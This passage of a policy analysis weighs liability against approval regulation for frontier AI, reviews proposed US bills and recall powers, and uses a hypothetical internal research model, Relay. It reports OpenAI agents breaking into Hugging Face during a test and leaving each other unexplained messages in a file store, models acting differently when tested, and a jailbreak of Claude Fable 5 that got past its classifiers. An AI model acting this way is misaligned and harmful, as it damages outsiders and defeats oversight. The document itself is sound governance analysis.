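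Victims can sue only if they know whom to sue. Shavell pointed to health and environmental risks, where harm may be hard to trace or may fall on many people. Autonomous agents can be hard to trace too. Hugging Face learned whose model was behind the July break-in only after OpenAI contacted it. If a stranger had built the agent from published weights, perhaps nobody would have come forward. Even when victims can identify the developer, they may have to prove that the developer, not the customer who deployed the agent, caused the harm.

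Liability is cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a reviewer has to examine safe systems as well as dangerous ones. That saving would matter a great deal if the reviewer had to examine thousands of new chairs, but it matters much less for a few frontier models a year. Two hundred well-paid specialists would cost about $200 million, and the delay from their reviews might well cost more than their salaries.

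The two tools can also work together. In Shavell's model, it is often best to set a minimum standard and keep companies liable for harm even when they meet it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies expect to pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

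On this reasoning, liability suits the everyday faults of AI agents, such as a botched booking or a deleted file, but is a poor substitute for permission when the damage could far exceed the developer's assets. The Hugging Face incident falls between these cases. OpenAI could presumably afford to compensate the victim, but the prospect of paying did not prevent the break-in, apparently because the responders had not recognised the danger.

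### Learning before and after release

People learn about a new technology by testing it and then by using it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model both in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In the first phase, the company pays for tests and everyone sees the results. If the company releases the product, the second phase starts. Use then reveals more about the product at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm as long as it stays on the market.

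The ideal policy sets three thresholds for confidence that the product is good. Testing should end in rejection if confidence falls to the lowest threshold and in release if it reaches the highest. After release, the product should come off the market if confidence falls to the middle one. An unregulated company in the model earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so it would release every product immediately and withdraw none.

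The model compares three tools for changing this behaviour. Under liability, the company pays for as long as a bad product is in use. Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator orders a product off the market once the evidence against it is strong enough. Under authorisation, the regulator sets the evidence needed for both release and withdrawal, but the company still decides how long to keep testing.

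The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, full liability is enough, because the company then bears all the losses as well as the gains. But a vaccine also protects people who never take it, and its maker cannot charge them. Full liability would make such a company give up on products worth having. Henry and colleagues find that authorisation is better than liability when these outside benefits are large. If they are large enough, the regulator should also shield authorised products from lawsuits and accept weaker evidence than would otherwise be ideal. When outside benefits are small, the best policy combines authorisation with some liability, which discourages companies from testing unpromising products for too long.

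Withdrawal regulation can remove a product at the same point as liability would, but it does not make the company pay for the harm done before then. The company therefore keeps testing a product for longer before giving up on it than it would under liability. In the cases Henry and colleagues focus on, it also releases a product on weaker evidence.

The mix of regulation and liability seems to vary by industry. Most ordinary products face little regulation and a lot of liability, while drugs face long trials and liability is rare. Aircraft are in between. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, whereas drugs take an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to approval.

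The benefits of frontier AI probably spread well beyond the companies that sell it. In this model, such wide benefits are a reason to prefer approval to liability, but also a reason for the approver to be lenient. The case for leniency is much weaker for highly autonomous systems, because some of the model's assumptions do not hold for them. Tests in the model are harmless, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In the model, companies can also always pay what they owe, and harm builds up gradually, so withdrawing a product can limit it. Henry and colleagues note that if harm comes as a single event, liability gives the company no reason to withdraw the product afterwards, because the damage is already done. They also assume that the regulator serves the public interest, though they acknowledge that industries can capture regulators.

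*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clearer only after a company has gone ahead, when undoing them is costly. Its main example is a merger. Publishing a model's weights is a more extreme case, because nobody can undo it. A later order can then achieve very little, so the decision made in advance matters much more.

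### How good the reviewer's test has to be

A reviewer can make two mistakes: passing a dangerous system and stopping a safe one. Suppose that a system is dangerous with probability p, in which case releasing it does harm H. Otherwise it is safe and brings a benefit B. The reviewer stops a dangerous system with probability s and wrongly stops a safe one with probability f. Compared with free release, review prevents an expected harm of p × s × H and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p) × f × B. Review is therefore better than free release when

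H/B > ((1 − p)/p) × (f/s)

If two of 100 systems are dangerous (p = 0.02), a reviewer who stops 70% of dangerous systems (s = 0.7) and 10% of safe ones (f = 0.1) will on average stop 1.4 dangerous systems and 9.8 safe ones. That is seven safe systems stopped for each dangerous one, so review is worthwhile only if a dangerous system does more than seven times as much harm as a safe one does good. The threshold would be 49 times if the reviewer stopped systems at random (s = f) or banned them all, because either approach stops 49 safe systems for every dangerous one on average.

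Delay reduces the benefit of a safe system even when the reviewer correctly approves it. If the delay removes a share d of that benefit, f in the formula becomes f + (1 − f) × d. For example, if a model would be useful for ten months before a better one replaced it, and the review takes one of those months, d is about 0.1 and the threshold rises from 7 to 13.3.

| Policy, with p = 0.02 | Dangerous systems stopped (s) | Safe systems stopped (f) | Review or ban beats free release if H/B exceeds |
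|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good test, no delay | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Same test, delay costs 10% of the benefit | 70% | 10% | 13.3 |
| Weak test, no delay | 30% | 10% | 16.3 |
| Random refusals, no delay | 10% | 10% | 49 |
| Blanket ban | 100% | 100% | 49 |

Review can also be too permissive. With the fairly good test and no delay, a ban is better than review once H is more than 147 times B, because the harm from the 30% of dangerous systems that pass the review then exceeds the benefit from the approved safe ones.

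The threshold also depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. For the fairly good test without delay, the threshold is about 1.3 if one system in ten is dangerous and about 71 if one in 500 is. Two people who agree about a reviewer's competence could therefore still disagree about whether to give it a veto.

An agency's power to refuse deployment is only as useful as its tests for telling dangerous systems from safe ones. If the agency can't tell them apart, its decisions will be no better than chance. But the power to refuse can also improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that companies run the tests a drug regulator asks for, and follow its methods, because they cannot sell the drug otherwise.

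The calculation leaves out several effects. A developer may fix a system after a refusal and apply again, so a wrong refusal may lose only part of B. Developers that expect a review may also build safer systems, which lowers p. But if someone can halt a dangerous system soon after release, H is smaller, which strengthens the case for free release.

### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The best-known example is the FDA's control of new drugs, which is the model for many proposals to license frontier AI. Carpenter, a political scientist, has studied the FDA for decades. He and Ezell argue that its system depends on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

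**The product is hard to define.** A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so the regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change should require a new approval. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the reviewer, but requiring it only for new models would miss an old model with dangerous new tools.

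An unapproved drug can be stored without much danger, but an unreleased model can be stolen, and it can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI found in July. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs, or the data centres where companies train and store the models.

**Nobody knows how likely the harms are.** Drug reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage and have good methods for estimating how often they occur. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 similar patients. Good behaviour on 3,000 test tasks doesn't support a similar conclusion about a model's later use, because customers will give it different tasks and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

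Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between harms that people can list but whose probability they cannot estimate, and harms that nobody has imagined. Testers mostly look for dangers they can already picture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors ran stress tests on the giant American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. A reviewer of AI systems may therefore not know its own s, because it can measure how often its test catches dangers deliberately built into a model, but not how often it catches dangers of an unknown kind.

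**The risks can spread.** A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but an AI system can harm people who never used it, including people in other countries. Refusing approval in one country therefore gives limited protection if a developer elsewhere can release a similar system. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement on minimum rules matters far more for AI than for medicines. But strict rules do not always lead countries to compete by weakening theirs. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA and gradually moved towards its standards.

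Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Enforcement has one advantage with AI, which is that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners can probably notice it, although training methods that need less of it could erode this advantage.

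Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval impossible. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the American government act against drugs already on sale, but not keep new ones off the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could likewise start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them. This is sensible for harms that are frequent and small enough to learn from. But as they acknowledge, a society may find it hard to recover from the most severe harms, so waiting for evidence of those could mean acting too late.

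### Objections to requiring approval

**Approval delays things people need.** People die when a medical discovery comes a year late, and they will never know that a reviewer was responsible. If AI speeds up research, delaying one model may also delay everything that other people would have built with it. Reviewers also have poor incentives, because the public blames them for an accident they allowed but rarely for a benefit they held back. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows that a regulator who expects others to judge her with hindsight will limit or delay approvals even when she is not waiting for new information.

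This is a strong reason to confine approval to the few systems that could do extreme harm. Refusing a new model in that group leaves its predecessors in use, so B is only the improvement over them, not the whole value of AI. A reviewer could also approve a system for a small number of customers first and widen the permission as evidence came in. Fixed deadlines would limit delay, but the record of drugs approved just before a deadline suggests deadlines can also lead to worse decisions.

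**Approval protects established companies.** A large developer can spread the cost of an application over billions of dollars in sales, while a new company may run out of money waiting for approval. Established companies can also persuade the reviewer to adopt their testing methods as the standard. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. Less competition would raise prices and give a few companies more power over a very important technology.

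A law can exempt small developers by applying only above a certain amount of computing power, and a levy based on revenue can pay for the reviews. These measures would protect most start-ups, but not a new company about to catch up with the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can watch them more easily. The regulator might therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry, which is what its critics fear.

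**The US Constitution makes it much harder for the government to stop speech in advance than to punish it afterwards.** When the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it held that any "prior restraint" on speech carries a heavy presumption against its validity. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that source code can be protected speech and that export licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a developer wanting to publish a model's weights could still make the same argument.

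The free-speech argument against licensing is much weaker for an agent that logs in to other people's computers, because a court could treat that as conduct rather than speech. A law that licensed large training runs or an agent's access to tools would therefore be easier to defend than one that controlled what a model may write. Such a law could still run into trouble over who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a court and prove that the film is unprotected. If judges applied the same rule to publishing model weights, a law that made the developer prove its model safe would probably fail. Liability would be easier to defend in court because it does not restrain anyone in advance.

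**Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe.** No finite set of tests can show that an agent will never do serious harm in untested situations. An agency that demands proof will therefore have to refuse every system, which amounts to a ban. If it accepts weaker evidence, its approval may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Drug regulators do not require proof of safety. They approve cancer drugs with severe side effects when the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular group of patients. An AI reviewer could likewise ask whether the evidence is good enough for a stated use, with stated tools and limits on autonomy, and refuse permission for anything wider. This approach works only if the reviewer's test can at least partly separate dangerous systems from safe ones. If it cannot do so for the most capable systems, the choice is between free release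 and a ban. If the chance that a system is dangerous is 2% (p = 0.02), a ban is better only if the harm from a dangerous system (H) is more than 49 times the benefit from a safe one (B).

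## Proposed bodies with power to refuse release

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. The closest thing is a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to *AI Legislative Status*, the law firm Buchanan's guide to pending bills. A developer can submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order, under its terms, creates no licence, so a developer may skip the review or release a model that did badly in it.

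A month earlier, when the press was reporting plans for such an order, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also thought a working group of officials and industry executives would give the companies too much say in how the government examined them.

The review may be less voluntary than it looks. Later in June the government used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which gives other developers a reason to cooperate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers face an approval process for which Congress has set no standard, and a company has no clear decision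 to appeal if officials keep it waiting.

China has had something closer to a licence since August 2023. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company must assess the security of any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Most chatbots fit that description. Officially this is only a filing, but companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models.

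A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets the pass mark for the assessment. The company, or a tester it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers can therefore predict the result fairly well. But the tests measure only what a model says, and a model that can break into a server could still pass them all. The measures also exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face would not have needed a filing.

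### Designs from developers and researchers

In the same week as Trump's order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) reviews its provisions in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. Developers would have to submit their models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release, but CAISI would have no power to block a release. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year. The blueprint would write the main duties in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the state versions.

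Anthropic proposed a stronger reviewer eight days later. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with a government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

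By October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and was showing it privately to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the terms, which Politico first reported. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer periodically. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

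The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but it departs from the aviation model, in which an aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA before it can sell a new design. Under the draft, a developer could release a model unless officials persuaded a judge to stop it, much as American officials have to go to court to block a merger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than a bill already before the House.

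Amodei went further in an outline on 30 November, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His proposal would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but he still rejected a general pause. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, replied that slowing down was not enough.

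In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

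An AI body with FINRA's funding and those legal powers could refuse a release and still pay its staff well. Without the powers, it would be little more than a better-funded Frontier Model Forum. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body funded mostly by five developers would find that much harder, even with a compulsory levy, because the five could easily agree on what they wanted from it.

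Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest projects need one approval before a large training run and another before deployment. Neither Hassabis's plan nor the October draft requires both. The first reviewer cannot test the model, because it does not exist yet, but the developer has to declare every large model before training it, including any it plans to keep to itself.

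### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. They had called for a single national framework in June, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, defined as those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

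The July text uses two kinds of outside reviewer. An auditor checks every year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence. The IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the IVO can see unredacted records at any time. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

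"Good enough" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage would pass if its expected benefits were above $5 billion. This rule is sensible for a product with known uses but weak for a model that does AI research, because the developer can point to enormous benefits from future discoveries, and an IVO would struggle to show that the estimate was too high.

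A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

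Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the idea, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He wants a competitive market of verifiers held accountable for real-world outcomes. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be accurate, as the bonuses did for Gujarat's auditors. But officials in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading within weeks, while a lenient IVO might go years before a disaster exposed it. An IVO could also protect its licence by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones easy to miss. IVOs would also compete for contracts from about five developers. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on the IVOs' independence, but each developer would still hire its own IVO.

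An IVO cannot block a model itself, but if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order against development, internal use or release. The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large harm. Read literally, the risk has to be present but the harm could be years away, which would give the Secretary broad power. A judge might well decide that "imminent" requires more than a present risk.

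The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better methods made a model dangerous at a tenth of the present computing power, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

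### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require its approval before a company could release an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three main bills to drug approval. IVOs would do the testing.

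Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the same week. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders, which would cover a victim like Hugging Face.

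The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, limit the resources the company puts into developing them, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE draft does not let developers choose their verifier, but it concentrates authority in a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. An IVO might at least say publicly that a model was dangerous even if the White House wanted it released. A government evaluator could do the same only if the law protected their job and required publication of the findings.

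In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test every model above 10²⁶ operations before its release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could release a model only if they complied with the testing programme. Compliance appears to mean taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully might still be free to release a model that did terribly in the tests.

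Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to hold a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Her framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter. Congress would also have to vote on each renewal for a leading developer, and lobbying would matter at least as much as test results in those votes.

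The table compares the main American proposals. The FRONTIER column follows the July text.

| | OpenAI blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Licensed IVO retained by the developer | Registered evaluator, whom the developer may pay | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can say no | Only the developer | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | New regulator in Commerce | Commerce Secretary |
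| Stages covered | Release | Development, internal use and release, but only by emergency order | Release and use | Release | Internal use and release, with possible limits on the pace of development |
| Standard | "Severe risk", which the blueprint does not define | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; an order needs an imminent one | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | The regulator's conditions for approval | Government safety standards |
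| Who must persuade whom | Nobody, since CAISI cannot refuse | Secretary must justify an order at a hearing, with an appeal to federal court | Commerce must persuade the judge | Developer must obtain approval | Developer must meet the standards; the Secretary must find a model unacceptably dangerous to block it |
| If no decision comes in time | Developer may release | Developer carries on | Developer carries on | Model waits | Unclear whether a finished test is a condition of use |
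| Status and start | Company proposal | Introduced in July; rules for IVOs due 180 days after enactment | Private draft | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft; most duties start after 18 months |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and could veto a bill. The SAFE draft, which has one Republican sponsor, is the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties. Public opinion may help the proposals. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast.

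### A research model that stays inside the company

Much depends on which stages a law covers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model called Relay on 1 March, using more than 10²⁶ operations, and doesn't intend to sell it. From 2 March, several thousand copies of Relay design and run experiments for its successor, and people approve few of the steps. During training, some copies learned to leave each other messages in a shared file store, as OpenAI's agents did, and nobody understands yet what the messages are for.

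Relay would probably not go through approval under the MONITOR Act. The Act's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to release, and Relay's developer never applies to release it. The regulator might first hear of Relay months later, when the company wants to sell Relay's successor and Relay has already finished its work. The regulator could still learn something by asking how the company built the successor and what went wrong in the process.

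Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company's framework has to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its IVO can inspect the records. But nobody outside the company has to approve Relay's internal use before it begins on 2 March. Suppose the IVO notices the messages on 20 March, concludes on 27 March that they point to an imminent catastrophic risk, and refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary on 30 March. Relay will have been working for four weeks before the Secretary can even begin to decide on the referral.

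The IVO might never reach that point, because it would have to connect some odd messages in a file store with a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. OpenAI's responders saw a similar message board in June and advised that the test could continue. An IVO with better incentives might be more suspicious, but it would have the same ambiguous evidence.

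The SAFE draft has the best chance of catching Relay. Government evaluators would test the model before 2 March and, because they work inside the company, might notice the messages during training. CAISI could also require people to approve the larger experiments. The evaluators might not recognise the danger, but they would be looking for it before Relay started work.

Relay's developer might get around this by calling the work testing. OpenAI's prototype did its damage during an evaluation, which a company could argue is not internal use. A law could close this gap by defining internal use as any use of a model's output other than to measure the model. Under that definition, asking Relay to solve a practice problem would be testing, but adopting its design for the successor would be internal use. Evaluations that can reach real networks would still need their own rules, since they can harm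 outsiders even if the company never uses the output.

Amodei's waiting period is aimed at models like Relay. It would keep Relay from helping with the successor until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May if the wait were 90 days. The wait would be useful only if somebody spent it examining Relay. A wait at the start is also much better than a later order, which can switch Relay off but can't make its engineers forget the designs it has already produced.

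The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. That definition leaves out Relay, which is not offered to anyone. The testing exclusion may also cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Another narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI would then know about trends in systems like Relay, but it would gain no power to stop one.

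### What happens when the reviewer runs out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished testing by the deadline. Khan concludes that the testing requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI could not block a model under the blueprint, so a missed deadline would only deprive the public of a finding. The same rule would do far more damage in a law that gave the agency a veto, because a missed deadline would then count as approval.

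Suppose a law gives the reviewer 45 days, a review takes 30, and the agency has one team. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team will finish the first review on day 30. By day 45 it will be halfway through the second and will not have started the third, and both of those models can then go on sale without a completed review. The agency would need three teams to finish all the reviews in time, and two of them might have no work for the rest of the quarter.

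Developers choose when to submit models for review, so they could create a queue of applications deliberately or by racing one another. A new training method that reached several companies at once would also produce a rush of applications, all for the models the reviewer knew least about. Unfilled posts at the agency would also cause a queue.

If an agency's failure to answer counts as a refusal, delay hurts developers and their customers. The third developer in the example waits 90 days for an answer, so a model that would have been useful for ten months loses about 30% of its benefit. In the earlier example of a fairly good test, review becomes worthwhile when the harm is 7 times the benefit. Delaying every model by 90 days would raise that threshold to about 26 times. A slow agency with an absolute veto can therefore be worse than no agency for moderate risks, though probably not for catastrophic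 ones.

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete. Each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and a company now can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

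Kelsey succeeded under a rule that favoured the company because she could decide when an application was complete. A reviewer of AI models would need the same power, or a developer could answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. But Kelsey also had to resist persistent pressure from Merrell, and a law shouldn't depend on an unusually stubborn official.

The FDA still treats silence as consent for drug trials. A company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. A trial exposes a limited number of patients under supervision, while a drug on sale can reach millions. Under a similar AI law, if the reviewer missed its deadline, the developer might be allowed to offer the model to a small group of approved customers from its own servers, where it could still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights would need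 explicit approval, since nobody can take them back. A research model like Relay should probably need explicit approval too, because it would be shaping its successor the whole time, even though few people would use it.

Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would not remove the pressure to decide in time. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines had a worse safety record, even though missing a deadline would not have put a drug on sale. A legislature could reduce the pressure by allowing one extension for each model, with published reasons, and by giving the agency more money when applications increase. Money alone may not be enough, because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a network of private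 assessors, which would have to be built first.

Starting dates raise a similar problem. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws, but the federal tests meant to replace them do not exist yet. Khan warns that Congress could override a working law, such as California's SB 53, years before CAISI had methods for measuring loss of control. The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place, but most of its own duties would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, a developer could start using a model like Relay without a federal test until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but no routine testing to show when to use them. Congress could shorten that gap by requiring developers to declare their internal models and admit evaluators within a few weeks, while officials wrote the standards.

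## The power to halt or recall a system already in use

Some faults appear only after people have started using a model, when it is too late to refuse its release. A reviewer then needs the power to overrule the developer with a binding order. Somebody also needs to be able to stop the system itself, so that the model answers no more requests and its agents take no more actions. A government can have full authority to overrule a developer and still be unable to stop the system.

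Stopping a model is fairly easy while its weights stay on the developer's computers. An agent has to call the model again for each step, so it halts when the developer stops answering those calls, assuming the system does not resist shutdown. Some of the agent's effects may outlast the shutdown. Switching off OpenAI's model in July would not have removed the code its agents were running on Hugging Face's systems or recovered the files they had copied.

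A developer cannot stop a model after publishing its weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and no authority can recall or pause it, as the South African news site TechCentral points out. Stolen weights are just as hard to recall. A government could order websites to delete the weights and large data centres to refuse to run the model. This would deter many users, because the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, but it would not stop a criminal group or a foreign state with its own machines.

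### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing security holes. Fable 5 was for the public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that seem to involve help with a cyberattack.

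On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

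The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

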